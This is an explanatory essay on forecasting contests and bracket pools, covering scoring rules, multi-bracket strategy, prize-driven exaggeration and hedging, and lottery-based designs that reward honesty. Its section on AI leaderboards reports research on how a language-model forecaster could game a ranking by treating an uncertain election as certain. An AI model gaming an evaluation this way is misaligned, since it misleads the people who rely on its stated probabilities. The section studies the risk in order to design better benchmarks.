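In the four-team tournament, an entrant with one bracket can expect at most 1.87 points. With two brackets, the higher of the two scores can average up to 2.69. The best pair is "A beats D in the final" and "C beats B in the final", which disagree about every game. Neither is the best single bracket, which is "A beats C in the final". The best pair that includes that bracket averages 2.67.

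Submitting different brackets helps an entrant only if the pool counts just their best one. If the organiser averages the brackets instead, the expected score is the average of their expected scores, so the entrant does best by submitting copies of the bracket with the highest expected score. Neither rule gives entrants a reason to reveal their honest probabilities, although in principle they could do so by submitting each bracket in proportion to how likely they think it is.

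Brill, Wyner and Barnett (2024), in *Entropy-Based Strategies for Multi-Bracket Pools*, studied how varied a set of entries should be. They simplified the tournament to 63 coin flips in which heads has a known chance p of at least one half. Each entry picks heads at random with probability q on each flip. To maximize the expected score of their best entry, someone with one entry should pick heads every time. As the number of entries grows, q should fall towards p, so that a large set is about as varied as the tournament itself.

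Brill and colleagues also found that entrants should vary their picks more when rivals vary theirs. This seems to contradict the advice to be different when everyone else picks favourites. The reason is probably that they maximise the chance of not losing, which counts a tie for first as a success. Copying nine identical rivals guarantees a tie for first but wins only 10% of the prize.

Decary and colleagues searched directly for sets of brackets with a high expected best score. They applied their method to a 2023 contest run by the betting company DraftKings. Entries cost $100 each, with a limit of 100 per person, and the sole winner out of 12,605 entries received $1 million. They estimated that their best set of 100 had a 2.2% chance of winning the million. A random set of 100 would have had about a 0.8% chance. By that estimate, a $10,000 stake would have returned an average of $22,000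 from the top prize alone.

In March 2026, two people at the University of Illinois took coverage much further. Fagen-Ulmschneider and Hyde (2026), in *Exploring The Best NCAA March Madness Brackets*, used the university's BracketOdds model to generate 200,995,836 different brackets for the men's tournament. ESPN's contest had 26,567,887. The results, on ESPN's scale, were:

| Set of men's brackets | Number | Best score |
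|---|---|---|
| ESPN entrants | 26.6 million | 1,810 |
| First part of the Illinois set, matched in size | 26.6 million | 1,840 |
| Whole Illinois set | 201.0 million | 1,850 |

For the women's tournament, Fagen-Ulmschneider and Hyde generated 200,903,596 brackets, and the best scored 1,900, compared with 1,870 for the best on ESPN. No bracket was perfect. Two of the men's brackets had every result right through 44 games, but both got the 45th wrong.

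The best of 200 million brackets can be identified only after the tournament. The researchers did choose a few in advance, picking those that the model had generated three times for the men's tournament and four times for the women's. One of the three men's brackets scored 1,620 and came 12,744th out of 26.6 million, while the other two did worse. The best of the five women's brackets scored 1,300. A score for the best entry measures how well a set covers the possibilities, whereas the energy score is calculated from the whole set and penalises scenarios that are far from the result.

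### AI entrants and crowded picks

People who ask a chatbot for a bracket may get the same one as everybody else. For The Daily Wire's *We Asked 4 AI Models To Do March Madness* (2026), journalists gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity the same statistics on the men's teams. All four picked Duke as champion, and three had Duke beating Arizona in the final. San Diego State University's *March Madness III* (2026) reports that a statistics lecturer there tried four platforms, and three sent all four top seeds to the last four, which has happened only twice since 1985. In Axios' *AI is ready to help you fill out your March Madness bracket*, a journalist entered three chatbots' brackets in ESPN's contest. All three had UConn winning the women's title, though UConn didn't reach the final, and two had Duke winning the men's.

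The Daily Wire then told the models to drop Duke and act as an "upset analyst". Two switched to Houston, one to Michigan and one to Arkansas. They still agreed on several surprises, such as Akron over Texas Tech and VCU over North Carolina. VCU won and Akron lost, so all four models scored the same on both games.

The points rule explains some of this agreement, because models with different probabilities can still have the same favourites. But studies that compared match forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup also found close agreement. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI agents forecast all 104 matches using web search. All four agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches. Their probabilities for the first-named team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by betting odds, and none of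 the agents had a better Brier score than the market. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) describes the forecasts of seven models as "largely overlapping". In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), a majority vote of the models got 65.4% of results right, no better than the best single model's 66.3%, because the vote had little independent information to combine.

A pool full of chatbot brackets might resemble the nine identical rivals and reward anyone who picked something else. But chatbots' picks can vary more than that. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) asked ten AI assistants for one forecast each of the whole tournament. Four picked Brazil as champion, three France, two Argentina and one Spain, which won.

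Shianifar and Faiud scored these forecasts with points for match results, group tables and the knockout stage. Total scores had a correlation of 0.986 with knockout points but only 0.055 with points for group matches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the most group results right, 46 out of 72, but finished sixth. GPT-5.5 Thinking got 42 right and finished first, 27 points ahead of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Thinking was the only model to pick Spain as champion, which earned it 20 points for the title and 12 for reaching the final.

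Two of the ten assistants got no knockout points. The published formula gives 2 points for each correct team in the last 32, and both assistants had ranked the groups well, so a missing or unreadable bracket seems more likely than bad forecasting. The ranking of the assistants is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because it is based on one forecast each for one tournament.

### Upset bonuses and confidence points

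Some pools award extra points for correctly picking the weaker team. This spreads the picks out but makes them harder to interpret. If the favourite has a 60% chance and is worth 1 point, and the underdog has a 40% chance and is worth 2, the expected score is 0.6 for picking the favourite and 0.8 for picking the underdog. An entrant who wants the highest expected score will pick the underdog despite believing it will probably lose. The pick shows only that the entrant gives the underdog more than a one-in-three chance.

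In a confidence pool, entrants also rank their picks. With three games, they put 3 points on one pick, 2 on another and 1 on the last, and they keep the points for each correct pick. Someone who gives the three favourites 90%, 60% and 55% chances of winning can expect at most 4.45 points, by assigning the points in order of probability. Someone who gives them 99%, 98% and 51% would do best with the same ranking, so the organiser learns which picks an entrant trusts more, but not how much more.

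Confidence figures that aren't scored give even less information. Each assistant in Shianifar and Faiud's study reported its confidence in every match, and the averages ranged from 61% to 73%. Confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.06), and no assistant lost points for a misleading figure.

### A probability for every possible match

An organiser can avoid most of these problems by asking for the chance that each team would beat each other team if they met. Kaggle, a data science contest site, has usually done this in its annual March Machine Learning Mania. In 2024 it asked instead for between 1 and 100,000 brackets and scored entrants on their average. For 2026, entrants had to submit 132,133 probabilities, covering every possible pairing of teams in the top division of men's and women's college basketball, according to the contest notes in *Kaggle Competition*. They could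 therefore submit before they knew which teams had qualified. The contest uses the Brier score, which replaced the log score in 2023, according to Pleuss and Turner in *Model Deep Dive*.

A four-team tournament has six possible pairings but only three games. Entrants give a probability for every pairing, and the organiser scores each forecast only if those two teams meet. Each pairing is therefore a conditional question, and an entrant does best by reporting an honest probability for it. After an early upset, the entrant still has a forecast for each later game.

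The probabilities also combine into a forecast of the whole tournament. If C beats A in the final, the forecaster gave the three results probabilities of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.4. The log scores add up to −2.02, which is the log of 0.132, the probability of that complete bracket. When Kaggle changed to the Brier score, it lost this property but removed the enormous penalty for a near-certain forecast that turns out wrong.

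An honest probability for a later match has to take into account how the teams got there. Suppose nobody knows whether B's injured star will play, and the chance is 50%. With the star, B has a 70% chance against A and an 80% chance against C. Without the star, the chances are 10% and 20%. Before the tournament, B has a 40% chance against A and would have a 50% chance against C in a single game. But if B and C meet in the final, B has already beaten A, which raises the chance that the star is playing to 87.5%. The right forecast for B against C is then

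0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.725

Decary and colleagues assume, as earlier bracket research does, that these chances are fixed before the tournament. This simplifies the calculations but leaves out shared causes like the star's injury. Forecasters in Kaggle's format can account for such causes, because each forecast is conditional on the two teams meeting.

In *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, LaRock (2026) describes the temptation to shade forecasts towards the underdog. He came 21st out of 3,485 in 2026 with an average Brier score of 0.120, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 throughout. As a former basketball coach, he used to want to lower a 93% forecast because upsets happen, until he worked out that this was "mathematically guaranteed" to worsen his expected score. If 93% is the correct probability, he is right, and lowering it to 90% would add 0.0009 to the expected Brier score for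 that game. But a model's probability may not be correct, for example if a star player has been injured by the time two teams meet late in a tournament.

Because each tournament has only 63 games, luck still has a large effect on the ranking. Pleuss and Turner came second out of 707 in 2021 and 430th out of 930 in 2022 with almost the same model. Prizes can also distort forecasts even though the scoring rule is proper. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest after estimating that two entries tuned to his rivals' likely submissions would raise his chance of a top-five finish from 15% to 25%, according to an interview quoted in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017). Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* describes his approach.

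### Scoring the final placings

Many forecasters publish each team's chance of winning the title or reaching the final, but not its chance in every possible match. Readers then tend to judge the whole forecast by its favourite. *Evaluating One-Shot Tournament Predictions* (Ekstrøm, Ley and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 World Cup forecast in which Germany was the most likely winner, with a 13.5% chance. Germany went out in the group stage, but the forecast had given it an 86.5% chance of not winning the tournament.

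They proposed the tournament rank probability score to judge such forecasts as a whole. Suppose T teams can finish in R different ranks, such as champion, runner-up and losing semifinalist. For each team t and rank r, let X be the forecast chance that the team finishes at rank r or better, and let O be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

1/(T(R − 1)) × Σₜ Σᵣ (Oᵣₜ − Xᵣₜ)²

where the sum runs over every team and every rank except the last, which each team is certain to reach or better. Lower is better and 0 is perfect. The formula is the average Brier score on the questions "will this team finish at this rank or better?", so it is proper.

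The four-team tournament has eight such questions: whether each team wins the title and whether it reaches the final.

| Team | Wins the title | Reaches the final |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.242 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.198 | 0.45 |

If A beats C in the final, the squared errors add up to 0.547 for the title and 0.725 for the final. The score is their total divided by eight, or 0.159. The same method can score an ordinary bracket, treated as a forecast with probabilities of 0 and 1, or a flat forecast that gives each team the same chances.

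| Forecast | Score if A beats C | Score if B beats D | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest probabilities | 0.159 | 0.274 | 0.213 |
| Every team equal | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Certain that A beats C | 0 | 0.75 | 0.373 |

The bracket with the most expected points scores much worse than a flat forecast, which assumes no knowledge of the teams. The honest forecast scores only slightly better than the flat one because the four teams are closely matched. Ekstrøm and colleagues found a larger difference when they simulated eight-team knockouts with a wide range of team strengths. Forecasts based on the true strengths scored 0.129 on average, against 0.18 for flat ones (lower is better). But the scores of the true-strength forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.048 between tournaments, almost as large as the difference, so the result of a single tournament can easily be misleading.

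The tournament rank probability score also gives credit for near misses. In one of Ekstrøm and colleagues' examples, a forecast for four teams gives the first team a 75% chance of first place and a 25% chance of second, and the second team the reverse. It does the same for the other two teams with third and fourth place. Each pair then finishes in the opposite order. The forecast gave every team's actual place a 25% chance, as a flat forecast would, so the two get the same log score. The tournament rank probability score is lower, and therefore better, for the forecast (0.188) than for the flat one (0.208), because the forecast correctly separated the top two teams from the bottom two.

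The log score treats all wrong places alike, however far they are from the actual place, but it is much stricter about small probabilities than the tournament rank probability score. If a forecaster gives a team no chance of winning the 2018 World Cup and that team wins, the log score is minus infinity. With 32 teams and seven ranks, the same error on the title question adds only 1/192, or about 0.005, to the tournament rank probability score. The log score is therefore the better choice for testing whether a forecaster can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

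In large tournaments, equal weights also make the title count for little. A flat forecast of that World Cup gets about 35% of its penalty from who reaches the last 16 and only about 4% from who wins the title. Organisers can change this by setting a weight for each rank, and Ekstrøm and colleagues suggest doubling the weights towards the top, as bracket pools do. The score stays proper as long as the organiser fixes the weights in advance.

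No choice of weights makes the score sensitive to correlations between teams' results. Suppose two forecasters agree on each team's chances, but one thinks the semifinals are independent and the other thinks A and C will either both win or both lose. They get the same score whatever happens. The log score on a chain of match forecasts can distinguish them if the forecast for the second semifinal can depend on the result of the first. Kaggle's format doesn't allow that, because it asks for only one probability for each pairing.

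## Why ranking and prizes reward exaggerated forecasts

Andrew Landgraf tuned his entries to his rivals in Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest, even though Kaggle then used the log score, which is proper. He wanted to finish in the top five, and the forecast with the best expected score doesn't always give the best chance of doing so.

Most contests, like Kaggle's, rank the entrants and reward the top few. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that organisers seldom pay forecasters according to their scores outside experimental labs, partly because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and costs less to distribute.

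### One question and three forecasters

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes a question with a true probability of 0.5 and three forecasters, who report 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. The forecaster with the best Brier score wins.

| Report | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning |
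|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 50% |

Consider a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.5 and competes against two rivals who report 0.9 and 0.1. Reporting 0.5 gives the best expected score but no chance of winning, because one rival will have given 0.9 to the actual outcome. Only a report above 0.9 or below 0.1 can win outright. Reporting 1 worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.5 but raises the chance of winning from zero to one half. Switching to another strictly proper rule would not help, because on a single yes-or-no question they all give the best score to whoever put the most probability on the actual outcome.

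A prize can reward exaggeration even with only two forecasters. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one believes an event has probability 0.8 and the other 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The second forecaster then has a reason to report an even higher number. They stop raising their reports when both report 1 and split the prize, since a lower report would win only if the event didn't happen.

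### A small bonus for finishing first

Forecasters may care about both their score and their rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who receive a proper score plus a bonus for beating the other. In this model, a forecaster who wants to beat their rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

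Even a small bonus for beating a rival can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster earns $1 minus the Brier score, believes an event has probability 0.6, and knows that the rival will report 0.7. Reporting 0.71 instead of 0.6 raises the forecaster's chance of beating the rival from 40% to 60% and lowers the expected payment from the score by 0.11², or about 1.2 cents. A 7-cent bonus for winning therefore makes the false report worthwhile.

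Lichtendahl and Winkler note that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, and that a decision-maker who adjusts for it correctly can still get good probabilities. But that requires knowing how much each forecaster cares about winning, which forecasters have little reason to reveal.

Exaggeration may even improve a crowd's combined forecast. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 paper, also led by Lichtendahl, in which the simple average of "gamed" forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones, under particular assumptions about what the forecasters know. They respond that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average in practice and can use honest reports. They also object that forecasters spend effort guessing what their rivals will do when they could be studying the question.

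Witkowski and colleagues prove that no scoring formula can always make honesty strictly the best policy if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. With one question and the rivals' reports held fixed, any report has one of four results: it wins always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. Infinitely many possible reports share these four results, so some false reports must do exactly as well as the honest one. More questions add more possible results, but the number stays finite. Always giving the prize to the same person would make honesty harmless, but nobody would then have a reason to forecast well. Witkowski and colleagues instead propose picking the winner partly by lottery.

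### Hundreds of independent questions

A common view is that these incentives fade when a contest has many questions, because luck averages out. There is a good argument for this if everyone is honest and the questions are independent. Frongillo and colleagues show that the top scorer is then probably close to the best forecaster if the number of questions is at least

2 ln(n/δ) / ε²

where n is the number of forecasters, δ is the acceptable chance of a bad choice, and ε is how much worse than the best forecaster's the winner's expected Brier score may be. With 100 forecasters, a 5% chance of failure and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives about 1,520 questions. Doubling the number of forecasters adds only about 140, but halving the gap quadruples the total. These are safe upper limits, and many contests would need fewer.

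Real contests often have around 100 questions, and luck can decide them even when nobody games them. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants who answered 100 independent questions. The typical error in their probabilities ranged evenly from 0 for the best contestant to 0.3 for the worst. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best contestants never won.

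Aldous explains this with 100 questions, each with a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random on each question averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, so they have around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. The best contestants submit nearly the same numbers and get nearly the same score, while the less accurate ones have hundreds of separate chances to be lucky. When Aldous made the whole field less accurate, with errors from 0.15 to 0.45, better forecasters did win more often than worse ones. His model assumes that contestants make independent errors, but real contestants read the same news and tend to make similar errors.

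A forecaster who understands this can deliberately misreport to improve the chance of a high rank. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knew the true probability distribution for each of five numerical questions and competed against 30 others. Honest reports put this forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one answer raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, the gain from distorting a single answer mostly disappeared.

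They also simulated contests with ten yes-or-no questions and four kinds of forecaster. The most successful were skilled forecasters who took the question they rated closest to 50% and changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random. Next came unskilled forecasters who got lucky, then skilled forecasters who exaggerated every answer a little, and finally skilled, honest forecasters. This order would depend on the number of questions and the mix of rivals.

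### Why the leader may hedge

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which the best forecaster gains by hedging, however many questions there are. This is a counterexample to a belief the paper found to be common, that contestants will be roughly honest if there are enough questions. Aldous made a weaker claim when he wrote that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". He was describing expected scores, and his paper ends by noting that contestants who care only about winning do best by misreporting.

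Suppose every question has one answer with a 30% chance and another with a 70% chance. Only one forecaster knows which is which, and the others report 0.5 throughout. Let f be the share of questions on which the less likely answer occurs. If the informed forecaster gives those answers probability r, her average Brier score is

f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r² = r² + f(1 − 2r)

This is better than the others' 0.25 when f is less than (0.5 + r)/2. Raising r towards 0.5 therefore lets her win in more cases. With 21 questions:

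| Her report for the less likely answer | Expected Brier score | Most upsets she can survive | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (honest) | 0.210 | 8 | 85% |
| 0.4 | 0.220 | 9 | 93% |
| 0.49 | 0.246 | 10 | 97% |

An informed forecaster gives up expected score to protect a lead, as MacKay did in his department's football contest. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that slows the game down when it is ahead, while the losing team tries long shots. They prove that when the informed forecaster's advantage is large enough and everyone else is nearly honest, moving her reports halfway towards 0.5 always gives her a better chance of winning than staying close to her beliefs. For example, if she knows the likelier answer to each of 32 or more questions has a 90% chance, shifting every report 0.2 towards 0.5 gives her a better chance of winning than any set of reports within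 about 0.04 of her beliefs.

The gain from hedging shrinks as questions are added. In the 30% example with 200 questions, the honest forecaster would win more than 99% of the time anyway. So the result matters most to an organiser who wants to use the leader's probabilities, which may be far from what the leader believes. It matters less if the organiser only wants to find the best forecaster, and Monroe and colleagues conjecture that picking the top scorer still works for that purpose.

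The other forecasters would not stay at 0.5 either. With one question and one uninformed rival, the stable outcome is that the informed forecaster reports certainty in the more likely answer and the rival reports 0 or 1 at random. Monroe and colleagues also solved a case with two questions, in which both forecasters randomize their reports, but they did not solve larger contests.

Two forecasters competing for a prize can stay almost honest when each is unsure what the other will report and puts their own chance of winning between roughly 20% and 80%. A forecaster's chance of winning rises with their score along an S-shaped curve. Evenly matched forecasters are near the middle of the curve, where it is almost straight, so the report with the best expected score is also close to the report with the best chance of winning. The largest gap between report and belief shrinks with the fourth root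 of the number of questions, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many questions.

These conditions are hard to meet together. The proof requires the difference in total scores to have a standard deviation above 4. If two forecasts are about 0.1 apart near 0.5, the difference on each question has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the contest would need around 1,600 questions. But over that many questions, even a small difference in skill can put one forecaster well ahead, so the chance of winning no longer follows the straight part of the curve. Forecasters might still report almost honestly in smaller contests, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

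Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return when there are more than two good forecasters. Each forecaster has to beat the best of the others, so even the strongest member of an evenly matched group will probably lose, which makes a risky, exaggerated forecast attractive.

### Leaderboards built on flawed scores

Some leaderboards have made this worse by ranking people on improper scores. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen examined Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website that recruited "superforecasters" from its top 2%. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open and multiplied it by the share of that time they had a forecast in place. If a question resolved early, the site counted only the time up to its resolution, so a few days of forecasts could count as much as a full year of them.

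Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event happens at the two-week mark, and that otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves no. A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0 after that. If the event happens, the score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, the first two weeks are only 2/52 of the average, so the score is (2/52)p². The expected score is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²

which is lowest at p = 0.74. The honest report of 10% has an expected score of 0.081, while 74% has 0.026. The same calculation for an event with a 1% chance that could happen only on the first day of a two-year question gives a best report of about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

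They give the real example of a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by a certain date. The crowd's forecast started too high and fell in roughly the way the flawed rule rewards. They doubt anyone did this deliberately. Forecasters may have learned it from the scores they received.

Good Judgment said that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the original research programme, which a US intelligence research agency funded, but that the other participants had voted against a correction. It added that the superforecasters' own platform used a proper rule. The solution is to weight a question by the share of its planned duration that has passed, so that two weeks out of 52 always count for 2/52. Metaculus already did this in 2021.

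Ranking forecasters against the crowd can also reward copying the crowd, even with the ordinary Brier score. Suppose a website adds up how far each forecaster beats the average score of the others, and three people have reported probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A newcomer who knows nothing about the question can report their average, 0.4. If the event happens, the newcomer's Brier score is 0.36 and the others average 0.387. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.16 and 0.187. Either way the newcomer gains 0.027, which is the variance of the three reports. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that someone who copied the crowd on every question there could reach the top 100 within months.

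If the website ranks people by their average Brier score instead and lets them choose their questions, they have a reason to avoid hard ones. Someone with an average of 0.09 would do better to skip any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, because even forecasting that probability exactly would worsen their average in expectation.

### Many questions, one coin flip

Even with corrected scores, forecasters would still have an incentive to exaggerate to improve their rank, and this incentive is strongest when the questions share a cause. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every question has the same chance of resolving yes, and a single fair coin flip sets that chance at either 1/4 or 3/4. Before the flip, the honest forecast for every question is 0.5.

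Suppose one fair coin flip sets the chance of every event at either 1/4 or 3/4, and forecasters don't see the result. An honest forecaster reports 1/2 and gets an average Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. A rival who always reports 1/4 has an expected score of 0.1875 if the chance is 1/4 and 0.4375 if it is 3/4. The average of the two is 0.3125, which is worse than 0.25 because lower Brier scores are better. A second rival who always reports 3/4 has the same expected score before the flip. But one of the two rivals will match the true chance, and that rival's expected score is then 0.1875, which is better than the honest forecaster's.

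The honest forecaster beats both rivals only if the share of questions that resolve yes is between 3/8 and 5/8. That can happen by luck in a short contest, but it becomes less likely as questions are added:

| Number of questions | Chance that the honest forecaster beats both rivals |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.3% |

Adding questions makes the result more certain, but it still depends on the same coin flip. If the questions were independent, enough of them would show that both rivals were worse. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that no method can reliably identify a good forecaster if a set of questions depends entirely on one event.

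With a joint forecast, the honest forecaster would still lose, but by less. Suppose the organiser uses the log score on 30 such questions. With separate forecasts, the rival who guessed the coin flip correctly expects to finish about 3.9 points ahead of the honest forecaster. If the honest forecaster submits a joint forecast that gives each result of the coin flip a 50% chance, they can't finish more than ln 2, or 0.69 points, behind, however many questions there are. But the better of the two rivals still finishes ahead, except in a tie, and the size of the gap doesn't matter in a contest with one prize.

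### How one winner did it

In early 2022, 508 people entered a forecasting contest run by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten. They gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions about the year ahead, and the organisers ranked entrants by log score. The organisers stated on the entry form that there was no strategic advantage in giving dishonest predictions. *Who Predicted 2022* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) includes the winner's explanation of his strategy.

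Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, wrote that he had tried to maximise his chance of winning and wanted a high-variance result, "since last place was no worse than second". He estimated his chance of winning as the chance that his predictions were accurate divided by the number of competitors with similar predictions. He thought that the other entrants were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also push inflation and asset prices, including cryptocurrencies, away from what most people expected. He therefore gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have given to each one alone.

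Russia invaded in February. Kupyn believed that without an invasion his forecasts would have been much worse than the average entrant's. His view on Ukraine was honest, but raising the linked forecasts beyond what he believed was gaming.

Another entrant, Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, used his pseudonym to explain that his expected score was slightly worse than it would have been with his true probabilities. Alexander had promised the winner "eternal glory", and Stein-Perlman pointed out that the form's claim about strategy was false for anyone who cared only about doing very well.

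These accounts show that skilled people distort their forecasts to win, but they can't show how much the distortion helped. Kupyn also credited luck, including a conversation about Philippine politics a few days before he entered. People who made similar bets and lost had no reason to explain their methods, so nobody knows how many there were.

### AI leaderboards

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI models in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. In their example, a system in September 2024 forecasts political and economic events in 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. A good forecaster would estimate the probability of each event under a Republican and a Democratic win, then average the two. A forecaster trying to top the leaderboard should instead treat the election result as certain and answer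 every question accordingly. It could even bet on whichever winner would make the following year easier to predict.

In a version of the coin-flip example that uses the log score, all questions have the same chance of resolving yes, which is equally likely to be 2/3 or 1/3. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 and averages −0.69 per question. One rival always reports 2/3 and another always reports 1/3. The rival who guessed right averages −0.64, and the other averages −0.87. The honest forecaster has the best expected score but, given enough questions, finishes second every time.

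This can distort a leaderboard even when no model is gambling. Suppose a benchmark tests 20 models on 100 questions from the example with chances of 1/4 and 3/4. Eighteen models report 0.5, one reports 1/4 because of a quirk in its training, and one reports 3/4. One of the last two will come first more than 99% of the time. A company that adopts the winner for the following year, when a new coin flip decides the outcomes, should expect a Brier score of 0.3125 if the quirk persists. Any of the eighteen losing models would score 0.25.

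Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the best of many models has probably done well partly through overconfident forecasts that happened to be right. The same selection can happen before a model reaches a public benchmark. If developers try 50 prompts on last year's questions and keep the one with the best score, they may be choosing the prompt that made the model most confident about last year's election result. Paleka and colleagues stress that developers can game a benchmark this way unintentionally while trying to improve a model's score.

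Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether models deliberately bet on shared causes, and they give a reason to doubt it. To make such a bet, a model must assume the same election result in dozens of separate answers, and models at the time often contradicted themselves. This is now less of an obstacle, since the most consistent models in Potash's 2026 experiments could probably keep to one assumption across a whole set of questions, but those experiments did not test whether any model does so to improve its rank.

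Scores from a single period can't show whether a forecast was a successful gamble or was based on good evidence about the election, because both could produce identical forecasts. Tests over several periods with different shared causes would help separate luck from knowledge, but they would not show whether a model's overconfidence was an attempt to win.

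## Designing a contest in which honesty pays

Honest reporting is a forecaster's best strategy if the expected reward rises linearly with a proper score, because the same report then maximises both the expected score and the expected reward. A prize for first place removes this guarantee. Organisers can restore it exactly or approximately, but the drawback is usually that luck decides more of the result.

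### Paying everyone by score

The simplest design has no winner. The organiser pays each forecaster $1 minus the Brier score on every question. Nothing a rival does can change which report pays best, so everyone should be honest. But this is expensive, because most of the money buys no information. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything earns 75 cents a question, while a good forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.15 earns 85 cents.

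Subtracting the other forecasters' average score fixes this. Witkowski and colleagues borrow the idea from a 2004 payment scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak. Let S(r, x) be a forecaster's score for report r when the outcome is x, and let A(x) be the average score of everyone else. Then

expected payment = E[S(r, x)] − E[A(x)]

The forecaster's report appears only in the first term, so her best report is unchanged. This holds even if the others know more, because their scores may depend on the outcome but not on her report. The payments also add up to zero, so the organiser can add a fixed prize pool and know the total cost in advance.

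Splitting a fixed pool in proportion to forecasters' scores isn't proper. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.5 and her only rival reports 1. They split the prize in proportion to their scores, each calculated as 1 minus the Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores 0 and any report below 1 wins her the whole prize, so she gains by raising her report to improve her score if the event does happen. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5 raises her expected share from 71% to 74%.

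Paying in money also relies on forecasters not minding risk. Economists often model dislike of risk by assuming that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of money. If a forecaster who dislikes risk in this way has no other money, is paid $1 minus the Brier score on one question and believes the probability is 0.8, the best report is about 0.70, because the payment then varies less between the two outcomes. Over thirty independent questions, the risks mostly cancel out and the best report is 0.796. If all thirty questions depend on one event, the risks don't cancel out and the best report on each is 0.70 again.

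Paying forecasters in chances to win a fixed prize solves this problem. Each forecaster either wins the prize or doesn't, so anyone who prefers to win wants the highest chance of winning, however they feel about risk.

### The event lottery

Witkowski and colleagues combine the lottery with the subtraction. Their mechanism is called ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecasting. With n forecasters and one question, forecaster i wins with probability

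1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − average score of the others)

where the scores must lie between 0 and 1, as 1 minus the Brier score does. Everyone starts with an equal chance, and the organiser moves it up or down according to how they did relative to the rest. The probabilities always add up to 1 and none can be negative.

The three forecasters reported 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1 on an event with a true probability of 0.5. If the highest score wins, the honest forecaster, who reported 0.5, never wins. Under ELF, if the event happens, their scores are 0.75, 0.99 and 0.19, and their chances of winning are 39%, 51% and 11%. If it doesn't happen, the other two forecasters swap scores and chances. Overall, the honest forecaster has a 39% chance of winning, and each rival has a 31% chance. Changing her report to 1 would lower her chance to 30%.

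With more questions, the organiser can pick one at random and run its lottery. Honesty is then the best strategy even if the questions are linked, because each forecaster's overall chance of winning is the average of their chances in the individual lotteries, and honesty maximises each of those. But this method is bad at finding the best forecaster. With n forecasters, no one's chance in a single lottery can exceed 2/n, so in a field of 100 a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. Some of this weakness is unavoidable. Witkowski and colleagues prove that for one question and two forecasters, under mild conditions, a contest that rewards honesty can't favour the better forecaster more strongly than ELF does without sometimes favouring the worse one. Under ELF, if the true probability is 0.8 and the two forecasters report 0.8 and 0.5, the better one wins 54.5% of the time.

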